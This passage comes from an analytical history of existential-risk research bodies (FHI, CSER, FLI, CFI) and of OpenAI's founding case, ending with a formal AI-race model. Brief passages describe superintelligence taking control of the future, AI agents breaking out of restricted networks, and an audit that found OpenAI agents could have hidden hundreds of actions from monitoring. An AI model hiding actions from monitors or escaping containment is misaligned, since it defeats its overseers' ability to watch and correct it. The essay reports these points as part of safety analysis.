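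Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, all at FHI, also pointed out that a calculation of a very small probability may be wrong. Suppose physicists put the chance that a particle accelerator destroys the Earth at one in a billion. If one such calculation in a thousand is seriously flawed, and the chance of disaster in those cases is one in a thousand, the overall risk is about one in a million. That is a thousand times higher than the physicists' figure, and most of it comes from the chance that they made a mistake.

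### From human enhancement to *Superintelligence*

In 2005 the IT entrepreneur James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, its largest gift up to then. A small part of it paid for FHI for three years, which let Bostrom work on these questions full-time. Ough repeats a story that Bostrom sat next to Martin at a university dinner for donors. Bostrom hired three researchers, including Sandberg, a fellow Swede and fellow member of the Extropians list. Bostrom and Sandberg lodged in Parfit's house.

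In its first major project, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008, FHI studied the ethics of human enhancement. It and a neighbouring Oxford centre concentrated on ways of improving people's thinking. The project had little to do with catastrophes, but FHI had few unrestricted funds, so its staff did what funders wanted and fitted their own research around it. They published 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, and Sandberg admits that some of this work was less relevant to the institute's purpose. In 2008 they held a conference on global catastrophic risks, where Eliezer Yudkowsky was among the speakers.

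The mission statements on FHI's website changed every few years, moving from understanding the future towards changing it. In October 2005 its staff said it aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects". By 2007 they were promising to pursue "big picture questions for humanity". At a strategy meeting in 2011 they described the institute as primarily about improving the future, and by 2017 they wrote on the website that it explored "what we can do now to ensure a long flourishing future". None of the versions Sandberg collected mentions AI, although it was the institute's largest subject by 2017.

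Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and the chapter on AI outgrew all the others. Around the same time, FHI's researchers decided that human enhancement was likely to matter much less than AI over the coming years, and most of them stopped working on it. In January 2011 they held their first conference on AI, where they circulated an early draft of the book and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind spoke. Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey joined as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012.

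The chapter became *Superintelligence* (2014), in which Bostrom combined the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses with an argument about speed similar to the Singularity Institute's. He argued that if one project reached superintelligence before its rivals could catch up, its machine might become powerful enough to control the future. He divided the possible safeguards into limits on what a machine can do and methods of shaping its goals. He thought the limits would help only for a while, so researchers would eventually have to work out how to shape the machine's goals.

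The argument is weaker if several projects advance together, because no single machine could take control as easily. But a group of competing superintelligences with bad goals would also be dangerous. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom had already worried that competition among machine intelligences might gradually destroy whatever people value.

The book became a bestseller, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it. Sam Altman, who had just taken charge of the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it "the best thing I've seen" on AI risk, according to Ough. Altman and Musk both took Bostrom's warning seriously, but less than two years later they were co-chairing OpenAI, which was trying to build the technology he had warned about.

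FHI's researchers were less certain about when any of this would happen. In the 1990s Bostrom predicted that enough computing power for human-level AI would be available between 2004 and 2024. The institute later surveyed experts in the field and found little agreement. Sandberg sees good reason to doubt such forecasts, but notes that later surveys have typically given shorter and shorter timelines.

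### Macrostrategy and crucial considerations

Bostrom and his colleagues eventually called their approach macrostrategy, the study of how present actions affect humanity's long-term future. Much of it was a search for "crucial considerations", facts or arguments that radically change the value of a course of action. Sandberg compares finding one to realising that you have been holding a map upside down. One example, from "Astronomical Waste", is that a small change in existential risk matters more than a long delay. Without that consideration, the number of possible future lives seems to favour speed.

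Bostrom argued in 2002 that finding life on another planet would be bad news if it had evolved independently. We see no sign of alien civilisations, so at least one step between a lifeless planet and a civilisation visible across space must be extremely unlikely. Finding independent life would suggest that life begins easily. The unlikely step would then be more likely to lie ahead of us, and civilisations like ours may be destroyed before completing it.

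In 2018 Sandberg, Ord and the engineer Eric Drexler weakened this argument. They accounted fully for the uncertainty about each step and found that an empty universe would not surprise even someone who began with optimistic assumptions. If they are right, the silence is weaker evidence about our own prospects.

This history also shows why macrostrategy is difficult. If one overlooked consideration can reverse a conclusion, another might reverse it again, and there is no obvious way to know when none are left. Bostrom responded in 2013 that people who are unsure what is valuable should protect their ability to find out. He recommended aiming for a future with more knowledge, better cooperation and more powerful technology, while protecting our values from corruption along the way.

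The order in which technologies are invented also matters. Nick Bostrom imagined humanity drawing inventions from an urn. One of them might be a "black ball", a technology that is easy to make, enormously destructive and impossible to defend against. People who draw it before they have learned to cooperate may not survive. This is good advice about irreversible steps, but it is less useful for choosing between two research projects.

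### CSER and a wider list of dangers

Huw Price, Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn announced CSER in November 2012, before they had premises or long-term funds. Tallinn paid the initial costs, and a humanities research centre at Cambridge agreed to host CSER. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh ran it alongside his job at FHI. After the announcement, Price approached FHI about applying for grants together. By summer 2013, the two groups had passed the first two rounds of a European grant competition with a proposal for "A New Science of Existential Risk".

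CSER's founders soon recruited people from other fields. The economist Partha Dasgupta, an expert on sustainability and obligations between generations, joined the grant proposal. In September 2014 Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh went to Berlin with Bostrom and William Sutherland, a Cambridge conservation biologist, for a workshop at the German Foreign Ministry on biological risks.

Luke Kemp, a researcher at CSER, and Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI gave a fuller account of why such a centre should study climate and the collapse of whole systems. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024), a revised version of an earlier paper, uses a method from climate science and disaster research that separates a hazard, such as a storm, from people's exposure to it, their vulnerability, and the effects of their response. A storm that floods an empty marsh is a hazard but poses little risk, while a weaker one might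 cut off a port that feeds several countries, whose governments might make matters worse by banning food exports.

This method can change which dangers seem important. Ord wrote about supervolcanoes as a possible existential catastrophe, but Cremer and Kemp argue that much smaller eruptions could be catastrophic if they damaged infrastructure that many other systems depend on. Someone who asks whether climate change could kill every human directly may decide that it couldn't and move on to AI. Cremer and Kemp call this question naive, and would ask instead how much climate change adds to the overall probability of extinction, including through its effects on other dangers.

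The two centres' work on these subjects overlapped. FHI had its own team working on biological risks. It also spent several years with the insurer Amlin studying the risk that insurance companies relying on the same few models might all fail at once, a danger Kemp would recognise. The difference was one of emphasis, and the strongest criticism of FHI's approach came from both centres.

### The dispute over "Democratising Risk"

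In their original paper, *Democratising Risk*, published on 28 December 2021, Cremer and Kemp argued that existing ways of studying existential risk were "not yet fit for purpose" and might even increase harm. They called the dominant approach "techno-utopian" and traced it mainly to Bostrom. They said it combined transhumanism, total utilitarianism (the view that we should maximise total well-being) and strong longtermism (the view that, in many cases, we should choose whatever is best for the very distant future).

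Cremer and Kemp gave evidence that few people hold these views. In one survey, only 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broad family of theories to which utilitarianism belongs. When the World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members in 2007, 90 per cent of the 760 who responded were men. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that these figures don't show whether the views are true, but they argue that a small group should not decide alone which risks everyone else will run.

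Cremer and Kemp's best example is a future in which people live sustainably and as equals for a billion years without much new technology. Bostrom's definition counts this as permanent stagnation, which puts it in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Most people would think it far better than extinction, and many would call it a success. Ord had tried to avoid this difficulty by defining existential risk as a threat to humanity's "longterm potential" and leaving "potential" undefined. He proposed that humanity first make itself safe and then spend a long time reflecting on what it wants. Cremer and Kemp reply that people need some idea of that potential before they can tell what threatens it.

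Bostrom had answered part of this criticism in 2013 by listing reasons to prevent existential catastrophes that do not depend on utilitarianism. The philosopher Robert Adams, for example, thinks we owe loyalty to the human future as a project shared across generations. Someone else might feel a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us, or observe that nearly everybody wants humanity to survive. Cremer and Kemp accept that many moral theories give reasons to prevent extinction, but deny that the same theories support strong longtermism. Cremer and Kemp are right, but researchers who want to prevent extinction need strong longtermism only if they also want to argue that lesser disasters hardly matter in comparison.

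Cremer and Kemp's criticism of that claim is their strongest. Treating existential and global catastrophic risks as separate categories requires knowing which disasters humanity would recover from. Economists struggle to forecast growth a year ahead, and nobody can predict how a society would develop in the centuries after a pandemic that killed most of its members. This uncertainty is a good reason not to neglect disasters from which humanity seems likely to recover. Ord partly agreed, since he thought it worth spending some resources on catastrophes that could make an existential one more likely.

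Cremer and Kemp are less convincing when they complain that researchers favour speculative dangers such as AI over those with more data, such as climate change. There cannot be much data yet on a technology that nobody has built. Before the first atomic test, some of the bomb's designers worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. We now know this was impossible, but as Bostrom pointed out, people have to base their decisions on what they know at the time.

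They also noted that Ord considered AI the greatest existential risk of the next hundred years, yet recommended research on aligned AGI instead of delaying or stopping its development. That was a fair criticism of much of the field in 2021, but it is less so now that MIRI campaigns for a halt and FLI has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

In 2019 Bostrom developed his image of the urn into the "vulnerable world hypothesis". If a black ball exists, he argued, preventing its use might require extremely effective policing and surveillance of everyone. Cremer and Kemp's most serious warning is that an authoritarian government could take over such a system. A tyranny that used it to rule for ever would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's own definition.

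They recommend citizens' deliberation and a more varied group of researchers. Both would help establish which risks people are willing to accept and make it harder for a few experts to talk themselves into drastic measures. A citizens' assembly would be much less useful for estimating the chance that a new virus escapes from a laboratory, and it could not include future generations, who have the most to lose if humanity dies out.

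Cremer and Kemp also want researchers to study how likely a disaster is separately from how bad it would be. The dispute did not split the field, and their 2024 version appeared in an anthology alongside a chapter by Rees, Ó hÉigeartaigh and four colleagues. *Extinction of the human species* defines "existential risk" more narrowly than Bostrom does, mentioning permanent collapse and dystopia but using the term only for scenarios related to extinction. This makes probabilities easier to discuss, because people can agree on what extinction is, but it leaves out permanent world tyranny, which may be the kind of existential catastrophe that a government is most likely to cause on purpose.

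## Beneficial AI: FLI and CFI

Many AI researchers disliked the attention that superintelligence was getting after Bostrom's book. Baum (2016) explained in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that existing systems were far from superintelligent and already raised other problems. FLI's founders worried about human extinction, but they needed these researchers' help. In January 2015 they asked the whole field to support a broader aim, which they called beneficial AI.

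FLI wanted researchers to aim for beneficial AI, meaning AI that is safe as well as useful to people, instead of capability alone. Its founders set out the idea in an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Future of Life Institute, 2015). The signatories observed that AI research had so far focused on techniques that are "neutral with respect to purpose". A better method of recognising objects in pictures, for example, helps doctors find tumours and drones find targets. The signatories recommended more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial", explaining that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

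A robust system keeps working when conditions change or when somebody attacks it. Fixing a self-driving car that recognises pedestrians at noon but not at dusk counts as research on beneficial AI. Unlike the machines in Yudkowsky's theory of Friendly AI, the car will never redesign itself, and its failures could never be an existential risk. Research on beneficial AI could also address the FLI founders' own worry, a superintelligence with bad goals, because that too would fail to do what we want.

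The letter was easy for working AI researchers to sign because it presented safety as an expansion of AI research and did not require them to slow down or give anything up. It praised the field's progress, raised the hope of ending disease and poverty, and did not mention superintelligence or extinction.

Over 70 researchers had signed by 11 January, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). They included all three founders of DeepMind and the president of the main association of AI researchers. Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of the neural networks behind today's AI, also signed, as did Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Ilya Sutskever. Sutskever was then at Google and co-founded OpenAI later that year. More than 11,000 people eventually signed.

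### FLI and the Puerto Rico conference

FLI was less than a year old at the time. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and his co-founders held its opening event there on 24 May 2014, according to the references in Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute*. Volunteers ran the institute. In early 2015, Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, quoted FLI's purpose as "to mitigate existential risks to humanity". This was much narrower than the aim FLI was asking others to support.

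The letter came out of a conference that FLI held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015, with support from Jaan Tallinn and CSER. The organisers barred journalists and promised not to share remarks without permission, as the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) records. After a morning of introductory talks, there were four long sessions, only one of them about an intelligence explosion. Bostrom and Elon Musk spoke at it, and Yudkowsky was on the panel. The others covered jobs, the route to human-level AI, and law.

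Some of the questions were practical. For example, lawmakers would have to decide who should pay when a self-driving car that is safer than a human driver still kills someone. About 32,000 people a year were dying on American roads, and the organisers wrote in the programme for the session on law that if self-driving cars halved that number, their makers would face 16,000 lawsuits rather than thanks for the lives saved.

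Most of the AI researchers at the conference guessed that human-level AI would arrive before 2060, according to Futurism's *What is AI?*. This is weak evidence of the field's opinion, since researchers who accept an invitation to discuss the future of AI probably expect more of it than other researchers do.

The *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (Future of Life Institute, 2016) credits the conference with three results: the letter, a longer document on research priorities, and a $10 million gift from Musk. The document, which FLI attached to the letter, listed examples of useful research in fields from economics and law to computer security. It also covered what the letter had left out. In a grant proposal included in FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, MIRI researchers noted that the document called for work on systems that could "surpass human performance in most cognitive tasks". The letter referred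 signatories to the document, but many may have signed without reading it.

### Musk's money and the 2015 grants

Musk announced his $10 million gift on 15 January, days after the letter that prompted it. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He agreed with them, so he decided to fund the research.

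FLI invited proposals and received nearly 300. On 1 July 2015 it announced about $7 million for 37 projects, although it now says it awarded $6.5 million. Musk's gift supplied up to $6 million of the funding, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. Open Philanthropy's money also let FLI meet Musk's requirement that it spend his gift evenly over three years, at $2 million a year. Without it, every project that lasted only one or two years would have left part of a later year's money unspent.

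The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* shows that the largest grant, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a joint Oxford-Cambridge research centre on AI policy. According to Sandberg, FHI's researchers received $1.8 million, about a quarter of the total. Other grants were much smaller. Heather Roff received $136,000 to study how people could keep meaningful control of autonomous weapons, and Moshe Vardi received $69,000 for a meeting in Washington on AI and the future of work.

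Several teams studied how a machine could learn what people want. Owain Evans pointed out that existing methods assumed people always choose what is best for them. A program that watched a smoker trying to quit would infer that he wanted to keep smoking. Thomas Dietterich, the president of the AI researchers' association, proposed systems that could detect situations their designers had not anticipated, and then act cautiously or ask a person for help.

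The reviewers funded teams with different theories of safety. A team led by Benja Fallenstein at MIRI wanted to find mathematical foundations for well-behaved AI. Researchers at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, thought that proofs about a machine's behaviour relied on unrealistic assumptions about the world, "thus not proving much at all". They proposed to let a machine make small, reversible changes to itself and to test each one against experience. Funding both was sensible, because the subject was young and nobody could yet know which approach would work.

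### What the grants bought

After a year and a half, the grant holders had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and had organised or taken part in 87 workshops, according to FLI figures cited by Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy thought that eight grants had gone to people or groups in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and that they would probably have pursued similar projects without the money. It had also become more worried that some academics were relabelling their existing research as AI safety without changing it. A broad aim makes this easy, since almost any improvement to a program can count as making it more robust.

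Open Philanthropy picked out four of the 37 projects as particularly likely to help the field grow, and listed nine others that it might have funded on its own. Many projects had budgets of about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected one graduate student to cost.

Small budgets may also have discouraged strong applicants. FLI had told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some leading institutions withdrew. Open Philanthropy suspected that this was partly why deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, was under-represented. With hindsight, the shortage of deep learning work was the programme's most serious gap, because deep learning has since produced nearly all the most capable systems.

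A programme director at the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic research, contacted Stuart Russell partly because of FLI's letter. Russell argued for including similar language in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. This is the best evidence that the grants and the letter influenced other people. Government funding for safety research would let academics do it without depending on one billionaire.

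The review panel also included Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. He argued that 11 proposals should advance to the second round. Ten did, and four of them won grants.

### How FLI chose the Asilomar Principles

In January 2017 FLI brought its grant holders and many other guests to Asilomar, California. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) describes a two-day workshop on the grants, followed by a two-and-a-half-day conference. FLI wanted to find out whether the field agreed on how people should develop and use AI.

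The Future of Life Institute's staff began with published reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI, according to its *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). They compiled a long list of opinions from these reports, combined those that overlapped, and turned them into draft principles. They then surveyed the people due to attend and revised the list heavily. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the draft, added principles, and sometimes wrote several competing versions of the same one. Finally, FLI asked all participants how far they supported each version, and kept only principles that at least 90 per cent supported.

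This is a demanding test for any one principle, but it doesn't show that 90 per cent agreed with the whole list. If a different tenth of the participants rejected each of the 23 principles, the average participant would have rejected 2.3 of them. The test also favours vague wording, because the version of a principle that commits people to less will usually draw fewer objections.

The final text of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has five principles on research, thirteen on ethics and values, and five on longer-term issues. The first principle restates the idea of beneficial AI: the goal of research should be "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". Others concern privacy, courts, weapons, shared prosperity and superintelligence. The principles have 5,720 signatures.

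### Two principles and two hard cases

The principle on race avoidance reads, "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." Suppose two companies are about to finish equally powerful systems. One wants to spend four months on safety tests and asks its rival to do the same. The rival refuses and plans to release its system in two months.

The careful company has followed the principle by trying to cooperate. If it now runs its tests, the less careful system will be released first and may take most of the customers, but skipping them would mean two untested systems. Its managers can't know that their system is safer than the rival's until they have tested it, so they would have a weak case for skipping the tests on the grounds that their company is more responsible and the world will be safer if it wins. They should probably run the tests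 and ask the government to require the same of everyone. The principles recommend "constructive and healthy exchange" between researchers and policy-makers, but they don't mention any authority that could force the rival to cooperate.

Another principle requires developers to take "strict safety and control measures" with AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve" in a way that could make them better quickly. A company might use one model to write most of the code for the next, while its staff still choose the experiments. Part of the loop that Good described in 1965 would then already be running, and each new model might do more of the work. But the company could argue that the principle does not apply, because nobody designed the model to improve itself.

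It is sensible to read the principle as covering this company, since the principle is meant to keep rapid improvement under control. Somebody must still decide which measures are strict, and a company could call its ordinary code reviews strict. A workable rule would need to specify how much of the research a model may do before extra safeguards apply, and who outside the company checks those safeguards.

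The principles still had some value despite these weaknesses. An open letter two years earlier had avoided the word "superintelligence", but at least 90 per cent of a conference that included many leading AI researchers accepted a principle about how people should develop it. This made superintelligence easier to discuss in public, though it gave no company a reason to change its behaviour when behaving well was expensive.

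### CFI and the two kinds of concern

CFI's founders had a similarly broad purpose, but they pursued it by setting up a university centre. In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, gave Cambridge £10 million for the centre over ten years. The Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) lists Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley as Cambridge's partners. FHI took part on behalf of Oxford.

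At CFI's opening on 19 October 2016, Stephen Hawking said powerful AI would be "either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity" (University of Cambridge, 2016). CFI's grant was worth $12.3 million by then (Guihaire, 2016, *Stephen Hawking opens British artificial intelligence hub*), more than FLI's entire grant programme.

From the beginning, CFI's founders promised to study the opportunities and challenges of AI "both short and long term", in the words of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*. Stephen Cave, CFI's executive director, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh later defended this choice in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019). They described two seemingly separate communities of researchers. One studied immediate problems such as privacy and algorithmic bias, in which a program treats some groups of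 people unfairly. The other studied less certain dangers, such as machines with broad superhuman abilities. They argued that it was a mistake to see these subjects as disconnected, and that each community had good reasons to take an interest in the other's work.

A bank that uses a program to decide who gets a loan illustrates the connection. If nobody can tell why the program rejects an applicant, it is hard to tell whether it is being unfair. If a much more capable system were pursuing a goal its makers did not intend, they would also need to know why it acted as it did. A method for examining the first system might help with the second. Adrian Weller led a CFI project on trust and transparency, according to the University of Cambridge's *Zoubin Ghahramani and Adrian Weller involved with the Centre for the Future* (2016).

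Present harms can also grow into larger ones. A police force might use face recognition to track people in one district, and a later government might use a better version to track everyone and make itself impossible to remove. People who want to prevent a permanent tyranny therefore have good reason to care about the first use. Regulators who learn to inspect simple systems will already have staff and legal powers when more dangerous ones arrive.

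These connections are real, but they don't prove the same research will usually serve both purposes. A method that explains a small loan program may fail on a system a million times larger, or on one that has reason to mislead the people examining it, so researchers have to check each case.

CFI's Kinds of Intelligence project compared the abilities of humans, other animals and machines. A chess program can beat every human player but cannot find its way out of a room, which a mouse can do. If there are many separate abilities, a machine may be far above us in some and far below us in others, and there may be no single moment when AI reaches "human level". This matters to an employer deciding which tasks to give a machine now, and to anyone forecasting AGI.

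Another project, AI Narratives, studied the stories people tell about intelligent machines. Such stories affect even sober reporting. Guihaire's article on the opening described CFI's subjects as ranging from smartphones to "'Terminator' style military droids". Tegmark had complained in 2015 that the Terminator "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI". The film's machines hate people, which was never Bostrom's worry. The film is also misleading about present weapons. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who signed the Asilomar Principles, feared that armies would use "stupid AI" that could not tell soldiers from civilians.

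Carina Prunkl of FHI and Jess Whittlestone of CFI argued in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that the distinction between near-term and long-term caused confusion, because people used it inconsistently and it did not capture the real differences in their priorities. "Long-term" might mean that a technology is far off, that its effects will last a long time, or that we are unsure about it. Autonomous weapons, for instance, already exist, but they could start a war whose effects last for centuries.

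### Agreement without shared reasons

The main objection to beneficial AI is that an aim everyone can endorse doesn't resolve any disagreements. One Asilomar principle is that we should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who signed the principles, took this to mean that researchers should prepare for the most capable AI possible, just as cryptographers prepare for the worst case. If AI turned out to be less capable, he thought, they would still be well prepared.

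Dan Weld, another computer scientist, signed the 2015 letter and the principles, and agreed with this one too. But the principle bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was coming very soon, a worry he thought was "a distraction". He was much more concerned about lost jobs and about terrorists programming an AI to kill people. In 2016, according to Baum, Kate Crawford of Microsoft had also called superintelligence a distraction from the real problems with AI.

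The principle Yampolskiy and Weld share would not help them decide how to divide a million dollars. Yampolskiy also overlooks that money spent preparing for a danger that never comes could have helped people who lost their jobs. In practice, whoever controls the money decides. FLI's reviewers had to choose 37 projects from nearly 300, and they could not have done so just by asking which were "beneficial".

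Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas offered the best reply in *Bridging the gap*. They borrowed the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same rule for different reasons. Suppose a government proposes a law requiring companies to let outsiders test their AI systems before release. Weld might support it because the tests could reveal how terrorists would misuse a system, and Yampolskiy because the tests could show whether a system resists control. They wouldn't have to agree about superintelligence.

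This is how much of politics works, and it answers the objection when one measure serves both sides, but not when their aims conflict. Someone who studies bias may want a company to publish its whole model so that anyone can inspect it, while someone who fears misuse may want the company to keep the same model secret. They will then have to argue about which danger is worse.

That argument has continued, with *AI governance must deal with long-term risks as well* (Price and Connelly, 2023) appearing in *Nature* seven years after Price became CFI's first academic director. FLI has moved towards demands that are harder for researchers to sign, including a pause on the largest training runs in 2023 and a prohibition on superintelligence in 2025. Supporting either means accepting that somebody must stop building something, which the 2015 letter did not require.

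## AGI for the benefit of all: OpenAI's founding argument

On 25 May 2015, five weeks before FLI announced the grants that Elon Musk was funding, Sam Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that "the answer is almost definitely not". If somebody was going to develop it anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested "a Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology on behalf of the world. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects their messages, most of which became public through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman.

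Google mattered because it owned DeepMind. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He gave no evidence that DeepMind held this philosophy, and its founders had asked for an ethics board. Musk's more general reason is easier to defend. In April he told an aide that he and the others had created OpenAI so that no single company or person would control the power of AI.

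In June 2015 Altman suggested that the mission should be to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". He and four others, including Musk and Bill Gates, would decide how to use the technology when it was unclear what would be good for the world. Musk agreed to all of this. By November they had changed the proposed board, and Altman planned to have the bylaws require the board's consent before anyone released a technology that might endanger humanity.

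OpenAI announced itself on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). Ilya Sutskever was its research director, and Greg Brockman, who came from the payments company Stripe, was its chief technology officer. The founders hoped to build an institution that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests, and they wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". In the copy of the announcement that Conn (2015) published the same day in *OpenAI Announced*, this phrase ends with "as is possible safely". Donors had committed $1 billion, a figure Musk had insisted on because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending.

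The founders' case depends on the claims that somebody will build AGI and that it matters who builds it first. It also depends on the claims that a builder that cares about safety can improve the outcome by working at the front of the field, and that adding one more builder will not worsen the race enough to cancel that benefit.

### Whether anyone could stop AGI

Altman had asked whether people could stop AI for good, which is much harder than delaying it. A treaty that delayed AGI for twenty years and then collapsed would have failed by his standard, but it would have given researchers twenty more years to learn how to control AGI. He also didn't account for his own influence on whether AGI would be built. Some of the people who thought AGI was inevitable were among those most able to build it, and Sutskever made it a little more likely when he left Google for OpenAI.

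The founders could answer that a few scientists refusing to take part would not have held the field back for long. Sutskever argued in 2017 that the oldest ideas about neural networks had been right and had only needed faster computers. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who later moved to Musk's car company Tesla, wrote in January 2018 that the core methods had hardly changed since the 1990s, and that rivals could copy any published improvement almost immediately.

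That argument is a convincing reply to anyone who thinks one laboratory should have abstained, but it is less convincing against an agreement between all of them. If progress depends on enormous numbers of chips, inspectors could count them, and data centres are harder to hide than ideas. By November 2026 people at OpenAI and Anthropic were themselves discussing whether to stop training still more advanced models, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), which drew on interviews by the news site Axios. Neither company had decided to stop.

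### Who gets there first

Brockman himself stated the main objection to the second claim in a January 2018 email to Musk: "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, good intentions will not protect the people who build one. If Robin Hanson was right that many projects will advance together, the first to finish may not have much of a lead.

Who builds AGI matters most when controlling it is possible but difficult. A company under pressure from shareholders might release a system before it had finished testing it. Even a company that tested its system perfectly could use it to dominate everyone else. Both possibilities are good reasons to care about who builds AGI, and also about the rules that bind any builder.

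Sutskever and Brockman came to see this in September 2017, while negotiating with Musk and Altman over turning OpenAI into a company. They told Musk that the plan could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create an "AGI dictatorship", but thought it made no sense to prevent that by setting up a company in which Musk could become the dictator. They also had doubts about Altman, and asked why the title of chief executive was so important to him. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough.

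The founders' other safeguard was to spread the technology widely. Brockman wrote in March 2016 that if many agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. This resembles a balance of power between states, but it is hard to reconcile with a race to build AGI first. Being first matters much more if the first AGI soon leaves every other system behind, but in that case no other system could keep it in check. The plan is coherent only if the winner gains a large advantage and then gives it away.

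Wide distribution also gives more people dangerous abilities. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) accepted that very capable models might make it easier to create a new pathogen, and wanted society to respond by building general defences against pathogens. He may be right that this approach is better than letting a few companies control superintelligence, but the defences have to be ready before somebody uses a pathogen as a weapon.

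Altman still prefers the risks of distributing AI widely. 444.hu's *„A világnak el kell fogadnia”* (2026) reports that in an October 2026 interview he called leaving AI to a single San Francisco laboratory a completely unacceptable compromise. He was willing to accept some fraud and hacking in return for the benefits of AI, but not catastrophic risks or a loss of human control. It is hard to ensure that only the smaller harms occur, because a tool good enough to break into a hospital's computers might also work on a power grid.

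### What a careful builder can do

OpenAI's leaders thought they could not make AGI safe without helping to build it. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that with enough money they had a real chance at "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". OpenAI later defended building frontier models in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, saying that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. This is plausible. Nobody could have used the programs of 2015 to study how an AI agent breaks out of a restricted network, because those programs were not capable of trying.

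A company that wants to stay at the frontier, however, has to do most of what its rivals do. In the same email, Sutskever listed what OpenAI needed if it was to be "in the business of building safe AGI", and none of it was safety research. OpenAI needed the best results in the field every year, 5,000 graphics processors instead of 600, more than three times as many staff by 2020, and "an overwhelming hardware advantage".

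The cost of this plan soon exceeded what donors would give. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024) recounts that by February 2018 Musk thought OpenAI could compete with Google only with Tesla's money, and that even then the chance of "being a counterweight to Google is small". He left the board that month, and a year later OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, compared versions of OpenAI's mission statement from different years and found that the 2024 version no longer mentions safety.

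Safety researchers also need access to the most capable models more than they need to own them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes how two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's internal systems that year and found a weakness that its agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Outsiders can therefore do some of the work that the founders thought required being at the frontier. But OpenAI had to give them access, and a less careful company might have refused. The third claim holds in a weaker form, that it helps if the people who run a leading company are willing to let others check it.

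### A model of the race

The fourth claim was doubtful from the start. Karpathy warned Musk that if OpenAI could not seriously compete but kept publishing its research, it might make things worse by helping Google for free. The founders could reply that Google was already racing ahead. Two years before OpenAI existed, three researchers connected with FHI had published a model that can be used to examine this reply. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can get ahead by neglecting safety.

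In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's safe AI is as bad as a disaster. The larger µ is, the more capability matters for winning compared with taking fewer precautions.

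Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to that team, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the reduction only adds a risk ε of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/n. At equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own choice, the gain equals the loss, so s = µ/(en) and the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). If µ is at least en, the teams take every precaution and there is no risk.

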